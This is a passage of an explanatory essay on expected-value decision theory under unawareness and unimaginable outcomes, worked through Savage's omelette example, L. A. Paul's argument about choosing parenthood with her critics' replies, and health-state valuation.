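# Expected-value maximisation when the consequences cannot be imagined

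## What expected-value maximisation asks an agent to know

Expected-value maximisation is a rule for choosing between acts whose results are uncertain. The agent lists the possible outcomes of each act, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the act with the largest total. Most decision theorists treat this rule, or a close relative of it, as the orthodox account of rational choice. Many of its well-known critics dispute how it combines probabilities with values. A different difficulty is that the agent must first identify the outcomes and assign those probabilities and values. Some consequences of an act may never have occurred to the agent. The agent can name others but cannot imagine living through them, and so cannot value them with any confidence. Whether the rule can still guide a choice depends partly on which of these two conditions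 holds, and partly on what the rule is meant to do.

### The formula and its three inputs

In symbols, the expected value of an act A is

$$EV(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,V(o)$$

where O is the set of possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and V(o) is a number that measures how good o is. (Much of the literature calls V a utility and the sum an expected utility.) The agent therefore needs a list of outcomes, a probability for each and a value for each.

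To maximise expected value, an agent must know how much better one outcome is than another, as well as how the outcomes rank. In the umbrella example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker thinks the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has value 5, getting wet has value 0, and staying dry with free hands has value 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank in the same order, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home.

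The agent must know how the outcomes rank and how far apart they are in value, relative to one another. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, because multiplying every value by the same positive number or adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change which act has the highest expected value. An agent who knows only that some strange outcome would be "bad" does not yet know enough to apply the formula.

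Probabilities also depend on the list because they must add up to one, which is meaningful only if the list leaves nothing out. The statistician George Barnard pressed this point in a discussion with Leonard Savage, the leading developer of the modern theory, printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. Barnard was talking about hypotheses that might explain a set of data, and he denied that anyone can list them all. The same worry applies to the consequences of an act. An agent cannot assign a probability or value to a consequence missing from the list, so a gap is a more serious problem than a doubtful number.

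### Savage's omelette and the small world

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, illustrated the theory with the example of making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and a sixth, still whole, may be rotten. The cook must break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage called the condition of the egg the state of the world, and each act has exactly one outcome in each state. The outcomes below are Savage's, but the values in brackets are invented.

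| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg lost (7.5) | five-egg omelette (8) |

Once the table is complete and the values are set, the decision depends only on the probability that the egg is rotten. If that probability is 0.1, the bowl is worth 9, the saucer 8.8 and throwing the egg away 7.55, so the cook should use the bowl. If it is 0.2, the figures are 8, 8.6 and 7.6, and the cook should use the saucer. The saucer is best between 0.125 and 0.6, and throwing the egg away is best above 0.6.

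Savage considered the objection that the cook might not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. He replied that this only means there are four states instead of two, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. He thought the same remedy would work for any such ignorance. It works for ordinary uncertainty, where the agent can put the question into words but does not know the answer, because the agent can add columns to the table to cover each possible answer.

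The principle behind the table is "Look before you leap". Taken to its extreme, it would require a person to survey every possible policy for the rest of life and choose one now. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" and added that people cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. In practice, they simplify the *grand world*, which contains everything relevant, into a *small world* with few states and outcomes. Savage had no general criteria for choosing a good small world and suspected that the choice is a matter of judgement and experience.

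Savage's later example of Jones, who is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping a thousand dollars, shows what the simplification hides. The value of "having the convertible", which looks like a definite outcome, depends on whether Jones gets his long holiday in a warm and scenic place, whether someone in the family falls ill, and whether prices rise. In Savage's terms, a consequence in the small world is an act in the grand world, with uncertain results of its own. The single number in the cell is therefore an average over everything left out of the description.

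Savage also specified that a small world should ignore distinctions between the states of a larger one but leave out no states, except perhaps those the person regards as virtually impossible. If only one egg in a dozen is brown, "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 different states of the dozen, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven. A small world is therefore shorthand for a longer table that someone could in principle write out. An agent who has never thought of an outcome has no fuller table in mind to abbreviate. The agent's table may lack a column, or a cell may omit a possibility, as when Jones averages over holidays and illnesses but has never heard of the recall notice on the convertible's brakes.

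### Missing outcomes and outcomes without a value

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, give a compact case of a missing outcome. A conservationist who cares only about weeds and pests can release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, or can go on uprooting the cactus by hand. She draws up a table with two states: the moth eats the cactus or it does not. She is unsure which is true, and she handles that doubt competently. If she thinks a drought is as likely as not, and gives the moth a 0.6 chance of success in a drought and 0.9 otherwise, she arrives at an overall probability of 0.75. What she has not considered is that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. (Australia did release such a moth in the 1920s, and it did eradicate the cactus. Some other imported controls there turned out worse.)

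This is *unawareness*, which means not having a possibility in mind at all. It differs from thinking the possibility unlikely or giving it a probability of zero, since both are opinions about it. On Steele and Stefánsson's definition, an agent is aware of a possibility in a decision situation just in case she could factor it into the decision there and then, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. The definition is deliberately broad. Early industrialists who lacked the idea of a global greenhouse effect count as unaware of it, and so does a person choosing a career who knows that jobs affect health but does not think of it. Awareness is also relative to the decision at hand, so the conservationist's knowledge about moths does not count here if she could not use it in deciding about the release.

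An *unimaginable outcome* is one that the agent can name or describe but cannot picture living through. It appears in the table, and its probability may be well known, but its value is hard for the agent to determine. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that having a first child is such an outcome for prospective parents.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the usual method of measuring values with three holidays. Suppose a traveller ranks Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff highest. To find out where Bangkok lies between the other two, we offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, and Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, then Bangkok is worth 0.75.

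If an unimaginable outcome replaces Bangkok, the traveller can still understand the question and name a fraction, but the fraction is a guess about how an unfamiliar life would feel. If the traveller has never thought of the outcome, nobody can run the test. Steele and Stefánsson concede that no choice seems able to reveal a person's attitude to an unconceived outcome without also bringing it to her attention.

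An agent who suspects they have overlooked a possible outcome can run trials, consult people with other expertise, or delay the decision. If they know the outcome but cannot value it, they may learn more from people who have lived through it, or may work with a range of values instead of one.

The border between the two is less clear than these examples suggest. If "factoring in" a possibility required judging its value soundly, every unimaginable outcome would count as a case of unawareness and the distinction would disappear. It remains if factoring in means only listing the possibility in the table with some probability. In an intermediate condition, *awareness of unawareness*, the agent suspects that something is missing but cannot say what. Steele and Stefánsson argue that reasoning about a suspected gap may differ only in degree from reasoning about listed outcomes that the agent grasps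 poorly. That seems right about how the agent should weigh the two, but it does not make them the same problem, because an agent who suspects no gap has nothing to weigh.

### A standard, a procedure or a representation

How much a missing outcome matters also depends on what the theory is for, and its defenders have had at least three purposes in mind.

Advocates of expected-value maximisation may mean it as a standard of what is best. Whether a choice meets that standard does not depend on how the agent made it. Moral philosophers similarly distinguish a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. The essay *Act utilitarianism* points out that a person who tries to decide every question by calculating total wellbeing will often produce less of it, so the criterion can imply that using it to deliberate is wrong.

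A standard also needs a list of outcomes, but the list need not be the agent's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Savage's theory is equally compatible with a list of everything logically possible, everything an outside modeller recognises, or everything the decision-maker recognises. On either of the first two lists, the agent's failure to think of an outcome does not change the verdict. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, its decision-makers did not consider the climate. Steele and Stefánsson judge that choosing water over imported coal was arguably still right, even though the decision-makers were unaware of one of the best reasons for it.

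A drawback of such a standard is that it may be useless at the moment of choice. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, reports his similar complaint that if values measure how good outcomes objectively are, the theory can assess even novel choices, but agents cannot use it to guide their actions.

On the objective reading, an unimaginable outcome has a value whether or not the agent can judge it. But most contemporary decision theorists take value to measure the agent's own preferences. If the agent has no settled preference about the outcome, there may be no fact about its value to use in applying the standard.

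Expected-value maximisation is far more vulnerable to missing outcomes when it is treated as a procedure, in which the agent actually calculates the sum. She can include only the outcomes she has listed. Because their probabilities still add up to one, the share that belongs to a missing outcome has been assigned to the others, and the result looks as definite as any other. An agent who doesn't suspect that her list is incomplete cannot tell from the result that it is, while one who does suspect a gap can at least try to allow for it.

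Many economists and some philosophers want neither of these. They use the theory to represent preferences that are already coherent. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy six axioms, then there is exactly one probability function, and one value function apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected value. The person need not have calculated anything. But Savage's acts are all the ways of assigning the listed outcomes to the listed states. An outcome that is not on the list appears in none of these acts, so the person has no preferences about it to represent. If the person later discovers it, the set of acts grows, and their earlier preferences do not determine their preferences over the larger set.

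Some acts can lead to an unimaginable outcome, and the axioms require an agent to compare every pair of acts, including these. People who cannot make the comparison violate the axiom of completeness. Some theorists represent such people with a set of probability and value functions instead of a single pair. This describes them more faithfully but may leave several options with none ranked best.

Economists have partly answered the objection that an agent's attitudes to outcomes she has not conceived of cannot be represented. Steele and Stefánsson cite Piermont, who shows that if a person pays to postpone a choice even when every plan she can conceive of is already on offer, she reveals that she expects her awareness to grow. They also cite Karni and Vierø, who give conditions under which a person's preferences reveal how good or bad she expects a currently unknown outcome to be. This expectation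 is an attitude to the unknown in general, and inferring it does not show whether it is sound.

### When a blank entry blocks the choice

An agent who uses the theory as a procedure and suspects a gap need not always fill it. It may be enough to ask how bad the unknown outcome would have to be to change the decision. Take some invented numbers. Option A gives 6 for certain. Option B gives 10 with probability 0.9 and something unknown, with value v, with probability 0.1. Then

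$$EV(B) = 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1v = 9 + 0.1v$$

B is at least as good as A if 9 + 0.1v is at least 6, so the *break-even value* of v is −30. An agent who has no idea whether v is 8 or −15 can still choose B if she has good reason to think v is at least −30. If she has good reason to think v is lower than that, she can choose A just as confidently.

Because the zero point is arbitrary, −30 means little by itself. What matters is its distance from the other entries. The good result of B is 4 better than A, and the break-even value is 36 worse than A, nine times as far in the other direction. Nine is also the odds against the unknown outcome, 0.9 to 0.1. In general, if A is worth a, the known result of B is worth b, and the unknown has probability p, the break-even value v* satisfies

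$$a - v^{*} = \frac{1-p}{p}\,(b - a)$$

With p at 0.01, the break-even value falls to −390, so only a very bad surprise would make A the better choice. It rises to 2 when p is 0.5, and then a mildly disappointing surprise is enough.

The calculation works best when an outcome is unimaginable but its probability is known. The agent then needs to judge only whether the outcome could be worse than a given value, not what it is worth, and people can sometimes do this for a life they cannot picture. Under unawareness, p is also a guess. If v might be as low as −100, for instance, B is safe only when p is below about 0.036. The agent must also have included the outcome in her calculation, for example as a catch-all for everything she has not thought of. Had she been wholly unaware, she would have valued B at 10 and chosen it.

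An unknown outcome affects the choice only if the options differ in their chance of producing it. If A had the same 0.1 chance of the unknown outcome as B and gave 6 otherwise, A would be worth 5.4 + 0.1v and B would be worth 9 + 0.1v, so B would be better by 3.6 whatever the value of v.

The axioms give only limited help in finding the bound. In a note to the later edition, Savage reported that he and Peter Fishburn had found, to his surprise, that his postulates imply bounded values, so no outcome can be infinitely bad. He had already thought this plausible, because people who say that immediate death would be infinitely bad will still cross a street to greet a friend. But the result does not specify the lower bound, and it covers only the outcomes on the list. A usable bound has to come from knowledge of the particular case, such as a contract that caps the loss, or the fact that using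 an egg that may be rotten can at worst ruin breakfast. The blank prevents a choice between A and B only when the agent has no credible reason of this kind to place v above or below −30.

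## Deciding whether to become a parent

L. A. Paul argues that prospective parents cannot put a value on having a first child until the child arrives. If she is right, they lack an input that expected-value maximisation needs for one of the largest decisions ordinary people make.

### Paul's argument

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, describes a childless couple who are able to have a child. They imagine what it would be like to have one, compare this with staying childless, and choose whichever seems better. Guides for prospective parents recommend something similar. Paul treats the procedure as a rough form of expected-value maximisation that does not require exact numbers from the couple. She also assumes that they can list every relevant outcome, so the difficulty does not come from unawareness.

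Her argument runs as follows:

1. The value of having a child, for the person deciding, depends largely on what it is like for her to have one.
2. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of her own before she has one.
3. A person who does not know what an experience is like cannot rationally put a value on it, even an approximate one.
4. Without that value, she cannot work out the expected value of having a child or compare it with that of remaining childless.

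Paul concludes that the couple cannot rationally choose in this way to have a child or to remain childless.

Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson to show that some experiences are unknowable in advance. Mary is a scientist who has learned every scientific fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she finally sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Jackson used the story to argue that the physical facts leave something out, but Paul needs only the point about Mary's ignorance. Before she leaves the room, Mary doesn't know how red will look to her, whether it will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul infers that she has no basis for assigning a value to the experience, and that assigning one anyway would be a mistake even if it later turned out to be close to correct.

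Paul thinks a childless person is in Mary's position. She has never seen or touched her own newborn, or felt the exhaustion, hormonal changes and attachment that come with carrying and caring for it. Paul extends the point to fathers, who often say they changed when they first held their child.

An experience of this kind is *epistemically transformative*, meaning it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it. A *personally transformative* experience changes who she is, for instance by replacing her core preferences. Tasting Vegemite, the salty Australian spread, for the first time is epistemically transformative but rarely changes who someone is. Paul holds that having a first child is usually both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, her 2014 book opens with the example of becoming a vampire, which would also be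 both. A human cannot know what a vampire's life is like, and after becoming one she may love things that disgust her now.

Paul does not claim that people should or should not have children. They can choose rationally on some basis other than what parenthood will be like for them, as when families wanted an heir or more workers for the farm. Such reasons must be strong enough to settle the choice whatever the experience turns out to be like. A large cash reward might be reason enough to try Vegemite for the first time, but Paul doubts that much could settle the choice to have a first child in this way.

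Paul also denies that a different decision rule would help. Under maximin, for example, an agent chooses the act whose worst outcome is least bad, without needing probabilities. Paul replies that the agent must still value the outcomes, and that calling one of them "Vegemite tastes disgusting" is not enough, because the agent doesn't know how intense the disgust would be. This is a better objection to expected value than to maximin, which needs only a ranking. A diner who is sure that disgusting toast is worse than toast with marmalade can order the marmalade without knowing how disgusting Vegemite gets. Maximin is less useful to a prospective parent, who would have to rank the worst life with a child against the worst life without one.

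If the argument works, it applies to far more than parenthood. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, suppose that Mary escapes and somebody asks her on a date. The date has a small chance of leading to parenthood, so Mary would have to assign a value to parenthood before she could assign one to the date. The same problem arises for any act that might lead to a first flight, a first love or a first bereavement, which covers nearly everything people do. This is a reason to suspect that one of the premises is false, though it doesn't show which one. Paul's article circulated from 2013, and by the time of her book she had narrowed her attention to high-stakes choices.

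### Can a childless person know what it is like?

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, answers that she did know what having a child would be like before she had one. She has a sister seven years younger, toward whom she sometimes felt parental. When a close friend had a baby, Harman saw how this changed her friend's days and felt a love for the baby that was new to her. Loving her own child later felt much as she had imagined. She warns parents who were astonished by the experience not to assume that everyone is.

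Harman also distinguishes not knowing which outcome will occur from not knowing what it would be like. A prospective parent cannot know whether she will have an easy pregnancy, a baby who sleeps or postnatal depression, but expected-value maximisation handles this uncertainty with probabilities. Paul's argument requires that she also not know what each of these would be like. But someone who has already suffered from depression may know a good deal about what postnatal depression would be like.

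Other philosophers have looked for parts of parenthood that are already familiar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Krishnamurthy's suggestion that babysitting, or even raising a cat, resembles parenthood in some ways. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations about what an outcome would be like are enough for a rational decision. For example, parents usually lose sleep and money, and many childless people know what both are like.

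Zimmerman and Ullman (2020) have modelled this kind of inference using a taxonomy of experiences, in which a person projects from the closest kind she knows. In one of their examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who has eaten green and red grapes comes across an unfamiliar yellow one. She can expect it to be roughly similar, and if she had never eaten a grape, she could fall back on other fruit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has rated every grape so far between 6 and 8. She can put the yellow one at about 7 and treat a 2 as very unlikely. If she can only draw on fruit in general, with ratings from 3 to 9, her best guess might be 6, and she should be much less sure of it.

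Zimmerman and Ullman conclude from their model that people can make informed decisions about trying unfamiliar things. How far this extends to parenthood depends on the closest kind of experience the person already knows. For Harman it was caring for a much younger sister. Someone with no such experience might have to rely on a class as broad as "large changes in my life", from which she can predict little about how having a first child will feel.

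Paul replies that being around other people's children teaches a person how to hold a baby or change a nappy, but that having one's own child is different in kind, partly for biological reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also concedes that Harman's earlier experiences may have been similar enough to parenthood to teach Harman what it is like. In that case, becoming a parent was not transformative for Harman, because her earlier experiences had already transformed her.

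This saves the definition but weakens the argument, because Paul can now claim only that some people cannot know in advance, rather than that nobody can. Her one remaining advantage is that Harman found out she had imagined parenthood correctly only after she became a parent, and a friend with a worse forecast might have felt just as sure beforehand. How often such confidence is justified is an empirical question.

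Amy Kind and Nomy Arpaly, whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also summarises, attribute the difficulty of imagining parenthood to people's limited imaginations. Kind thinks that imaginable and unimaginable experiences differ only in degree. Most people can imagine babysitting for the first time, and she thinks someone with a good enough imagination could scale up from there to parenthood. Arpaly thinks most people are bad at imagining, partly because they overlook details that matter. Few people, for example, have considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. She thinks people are also overconfident, as when a family disbelieves a depressed relative because they are sure they know how she must feel.

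The giraffe example suggests that when people seem unable to imagine a listed outcome, they are sometimes just unaware of things it could include. A man who cannot say what fatherhood would be like may be able to judge a year of broken sleep, or a quarrel with his wife about whose turn it is, once somebody mentions them. Paul excludes these cases by assuming that the list is complete. Real couples can remedy some of their ignorance by asking parents what they had failed to think of.

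Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, doubts that art or a well-trained imagination can fill in what a person has not experienced. She gives the example of telling a Vietnam veteran that you know what the war was like because you have seen a graphic film about it. Her examples make it plausible that something is always missing, but this matters to the decision only if the missing part would change the value enough to reverse the choice. Kind's and Arpaly's answers look weakest when someone would gain or lose a whole sense, because the person may have no similar experience to start from.

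### Valuing an experience without knowing how it feels

Even if nobody can know in advance what parenthood is like, it does not follow that nobody can estimate its value, and Dougherty and colleagues think Paul's argument fails here. How an experience feels is different from how much a person values it. For example, Mary may prefer sugar to salt while her prison guard has the opposite preference. A person can therefore have evidence about an experience's value without knowing how it feels.

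They imagine that Mary hears of a Mystery Closet at a funfair. Entry is free, and the experience inside is so rare that hardly anyone has had it before. All of the closet's thousands of customers have said they greatly valued it. Mary has excellent reason to go in, even though she has no idea what happens inside. Harman makes the same point with two boxes. Everyone who opened the first is glad they did and seems to live a more fulfilling life, while everyone who opened the second had a horrible time and has seemed less happy ever since. A person could sensibly open the first box and leave the second shut.

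The same is true of extreme cases outside fiction. Most people have never suffered extreme torture, but they would be right to refuse to undergo it for a couple of dollars. People can also learn about an experience by watching others have it. Nobody knows what it is like to be a dog, but Dougherty and colleagues describe one bounding along a beach with its tail wagging and reasonably conclude that it is having a good time.

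These cases refute the general claim that an agent must know what an experience is like to value it. Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul accepted in correspondence that relying on testimony can be rational in the closet case. She replied that people differ widely in how they value the experiences she has in mind.

Parenthood is certainly one of these. Paul divides parents into those who are better off than they would have been without children and those who are worse off, and divides childless people in the corresponding way. If the lucky parents greatly outnumbered the unlucky ones, and the reverse held among the childless, a person could have a child on the strength of the numbers. The surveys Paul cites do not support this. On many measures parents with children at home report lower life satisfaction on average, although one study found that fathers were more satisfied than other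 men and mothers were not more satisfied than other women. (Such comparisons are between different people, so they don't directly show how any parent would have fared without children.)

Harman identifies another weakness in what parents report. A mother may reasonably be glad that her child exists, and glad to be the person she has become, even if her life would have gone better without the child. If she bases her answer to "Was it worth it?" on this gladness, her answer is misleading. Harman still thinks testimony can be useful, because asking the mother why she thinks her life is better can show whether her judgement rests on her attachment to the child.

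According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Moss objects that other people's results may not apply to the person choosing. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who will decline one, or is unsure whether she will, cannot claim to know that her own chance is 50 per cent. Statisticians call the group whose frequency is used to estimate an individual's chance a *reference class*, and prospective parents may belong to a relevant class without knowing it.

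Expected-value maximisation needs probabilities, though, and a woman can have these without the knowledge Moss describes. Suppose a fifth of women decline. The figure for the others must then be 60 per cent, because 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.5. If our undecided woman thinks she is as likely to decline as not, and has no other relevant evidence, she can put her chance of a miraculous birth at 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. She cannot do this calculation if she merely suspects that some unidentified trait sets her apart. She might instead use imprecise probabilities, perhaps the whole range from 0.1 to 0.6.

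Dougherty and colleagues reply that such difficulties are not limited to unfamiliar experiences. They borrow Adam Elga's example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, although everyone knows what toothpaste is like. On their view, the decision about parenthood is hard because the evidence is sparse and messy, and unfamiliarity adds no further difficulty. That seems right in principle, but in practice unfamiliarity tends to make the evidence worse, because the agent cannot check what other people tell her against her own experience.

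### Paul's reply about authenticity

Paul has another reason to resist decisions based on other people's reports. She imagines Sally, who has always expected a child to make her happy but decides against having one only because the figures show that childless people fare better. She also imagines Anne, who has always expected motherhood to make her miserable but has a child because, in her world, the figures show that parents fare better. Paul finds both decisions bizarre because each woman ignores her own feelings.

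Dougherty and colleagues do not find Anne bizarre, because she has revised her earlier opinion after receiving evidence that parenthood would satisfy her own preferences. They suspect that people confuse two senses of a "first-personal" decision. In the first, the agent imagines the experience from the inside; in the second, she aims to satisfy her own desires, and can use evidence from any source to do so. They connect authenticity only with the second.

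In her 2019 reply, Paul allows that expert advice can supply the missing values, but says that it does not help the agent understand what she is choosing. That understanding matters when the choice requires serious sacrifices. A woman with a thriving career may have to give up travel and promotion for a child, and she wants to know what she would get in return so that she can judge whether she is willing to give them up. Paul adds that reports of happiness come from people whom the experience has already changed. She writes that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems content, but that this is no reason to have one.

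Many people seem to share something of Paul's concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) in which participants considered choices such as one between two romantic partners. One partner was the better match according to a method the participants were to treat as accurate, and the other felt right. Participants leaned strongly towards the partner who felt right. They favoured intuition over deliberation when they thought a choice involved authenticity. This is evidence of what people want from such decisions, but it doesn't show that the preference is rational.

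The lobotomy example is partly about a different problem, personal transformation. Most of us would refuse the operation even if we knew exactly how contented the patients felt, because we would not want to become like them. Paul insists that epistemic and personal transformation are inseparable in life-defining cases, because the new knowledge is so profound that it changes the person. That may be so, but the two still cause different problems for the calculation. Not knowing how parenthood feels leaves us without a value to enter, whereas a change of preferences may give us two values that conflict.

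### An outcome with a question mark in it

Krister Bykvist and H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), offer a way to see how much it matters that a prospective parent cannot imagine what having a child will be like. They represent an outcome as a list of aspects. She can fill in many of them, such as the money she will spend and the relationships she will have, but she puts a question mark for the outcome's *texture*, meaning how it feels from the inside.

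The question mark resembles a catch-all outcome, and *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences* (Bykvist 2019) connects Paul's problem with research on awareness of unawareness and awareness growth. But unlike someone who merely suspects that she has overlooked something, a prospective parent knows which aspect of the outcome is unknown to her and that having the child will reveal it.

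In an invented example, a woman values her childless future at 20. For a future with a child, she gives 40 to a lasting relationship with a son or daughter and 5 to her parents' delight, then subtracts 3 for lost sleep, 5 for money and 7 for a slower career. These known aspects come to 30, so if the texture is worth t, the total is 30 + t. The two futures are equal in value when t is −10. Whether she should have a child depends on what else she can say about t.

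| What she can say about texture | Value of having a child | Choice against 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Between −5 and 15 | 25 to 45 | Have a child |
| Between −30 and 30, no probabilities | 0 to 60 | Unsettled |
| −30, 0 or 20, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 | 30 | Have a child |
| −30, 0 or 20, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 19 | Remain childless |
| Nothing | 30 + ? | Unsettled |

In the first row, the known aspects settle the choice even though she has no idea where in the range the texture lies. In the third and fourth rows she needs probabilities, but she still doesn't need to know how any of the textures would feel. If she cannot decide between those two sets of probabilities, the expected value lies somewhere from 19 to 30, and the choice is unsettled again. The last row is Paul's case, where the agent cares about texture but sets no bound on it and gives it no probabilities.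 She therefore has nothing to compare with 20, and more information about school fees will not help her.

Paul's argument works only for the agent in the last row. In a footnote, Paul says that a prospective parent cannot meet the standard even of more tolerant models of choice, which do not require precise values, because she cannot restrict the range of values and probabilities "in any reasonable way". This is hard to believe of most people. They have watched parents for decades and heard their complaints, and few would hesitate to say that parenthood is very unlikely to feel as bad as torture, which they have not experienced either. Such a bound may be too loose to settle the choice, but anyone who can set it is not in the last row. Paul's problem remains for an agent who really cannot set any bound, or who thinks that none of this evidence applies to her.

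The arithmetic assumes that each aspect adds a separate amount, but Paul gives a reason to doubt this. She argues that a woman cannot know how she will respond to the other things she gains and gives up until she has felt the attachment to her own child. Reading picture books to a toddler is different when the toddler is one's own, and missing a promotion may also feel different once one has a child. If Paul is right, the −7 for a slower career is also a guess about what an unfamiliar experience will be like. The agent would then have to put her bound on the life as a whole, which is harder, although evidence about how parents fare overall is directly relevant.

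Someone who attaches little importance to texture could ignore the question mark. Paul reports Bykvist's suggestion that her concern with it is "texture fetishism". She replied that people who must give up one kind of life for another are right to care what each would be like. That defends caring about texture, but the rest of the list would be irrelevant only if texture had to outweigh every other aspect, and her reply doesn't show that it must.

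### Choosing whether to find out

Paul does offer a way to choose rationally. The agent should ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like, instead of asking what it would be like. Discovery has a value of its own for her, which Paul calls revelatory. In a review of Paul's book *Transformative Experience*, Bykvist (2015) explains that discovery has this value whether the experiences are good or bad. The agent can have a child if she wants the revelation, or decline if she would rather keep her present life.

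The proposal suits some choices well. Bykvist agrees that it is sensible to try durian, a pungent fruit, just to find out how it tastes, if it is safe and nothing else is at stake. But having a child or joining a war for the same reason would usually sound frivolous and self-absorbed. He also doubts that discovery is valuable in quite the way Paul needs, because people who are curious about durian want to know how it tastes and don't care what it feels like to find out.

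Bykvist and Stefánsson object that the proposal fails for the agent who needed it. Suppose the woman in the example above values the revelation at 15. Having a child is then worth 45 + t, and the break-even value of t falls from −10 to −25. If she is sure that t is at least −20, this helps her, because the total must now be at least 25, where before it could have been as low as 10. If she can put no lower bound on t, it doesn't help, because the revelation comes with the life it reveals, and for all she can say that life is so terrible that t is below −25.

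Paul's argument began from the idea that what parenthood is like largely determines its value. An agent who accepts this has no good reason to disregard what the next few decades will be like just because she is curious about it. This is a problem if Paul tells her to ignore t and decide on the revelation alone.

Even someone who can set a bound faces further difficulties. *Choosing to be changed* objects that choosing only for the sake of revelation overlooks moral reasons and the agent's practical identity, roughly the roles and commitments by which she understands herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Agnes Callard points out that revelation gives an agent no way to value one discovery above another, which matters when both options are transformative, such as motherhood and a career as a soldier. Callard proposes aspiration instead. A newcomer to wine can sensibly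 start tasting because she hopes to appreciate it one day, though she has only a vague idea of what she will appreciate. Prospective parents likewise often spend years learning about parenthood before they decide, so the leap may be less sudden than Paul supposes.

By 2019 Paul was describing the choice somewhat differently. She wrote that someone who authentically chooses parenthood chooses to discover a new self, and that someone who authentically refuses it chooses to remain the self she is, even if she would have been happier as a parent. In the same symposium McCoy and Ullman imagined a machine that has to make such a choice but cannot determine the values. The computation would be hard, but the machine presumably would not agonise. They suggested that people agonise partly because any choice closes off selves they might have become. If so, some of the distress would remain even after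 a person had found a value for every outcome.

### When the parent would want different things

The new self may also rank the outcomes differently. To take account of this, Richard Pettigrew has proposed treating a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group, giving each a weight, and adding up their weighted values, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. If the agent is unsure what she will come to want, she also weights each possible future self by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring past selves, that a woman now rates life with a child at 4 and life without one at 6. If she became a parent, she would rate life with the child at 9, and if she remained childless, she would still rate that life at 6. If her present self has a weight of 0.4 and her future self 0.6, having a child scores 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 9 = 7, and remaining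 childless scores 6. If she gives her present self more than 0.6 of the weight, remaining childless scores higher, so she needs some reason for the weights she picks. Paul replied in 2022 that this treats a future self as a third party, when the difficulty is how to choose for someone who is supposed to be oneself. She added that comparing the values of different selves, as the method requires, may not be meaningful. If the parent's 9 corresponds to only 6 on the present woman's scale, having a child scores 5.2 and she should remain childless. Pettigrew has suggested a method for matching the scales. Without one that works, the sum is not well defined, even for a woman who knows exactly what she will want and how parenthood will feel.

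## Judging life with an illness one has never had

Paul and her critics disagree about how well a person can judge a life she has not led. Illness gives researchers a better way to check this than parenthood does. Healthy people can predict how they would fare with kidney failure, and patients can report how they actually fare. Because hardly anyone chooses kidney failure, people's choices distort this comparison less than they distort one between parents and childless people. Doctors can describe the illness and often estimate its probability, so it is on the agent's list of outcomes, but its value is in doubt.

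### Putting a number on a state of health

Health economists use a scale on which 0 stands for being dead and 1 for full health. One way to place an illness on it is the *time trade-off*. An interviewer offers a choice between ten years with a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag) and x years in full health, and changes x until the person finds the two equally good. If every year in the same state counts equally, the value h of a year with a colostomy satisfies

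$$10h = x \times 1$$

A person who settles on eight years has h = 0.8, because she would give up two of her ten years to avoid the colostomy. The *standard gamble* is the lottery from the holiday example, with full health in place of Cardiff and death in place of Amsterdam. (The two methods can disagree in practice, for instance because some people dislike gambling with their lives.)

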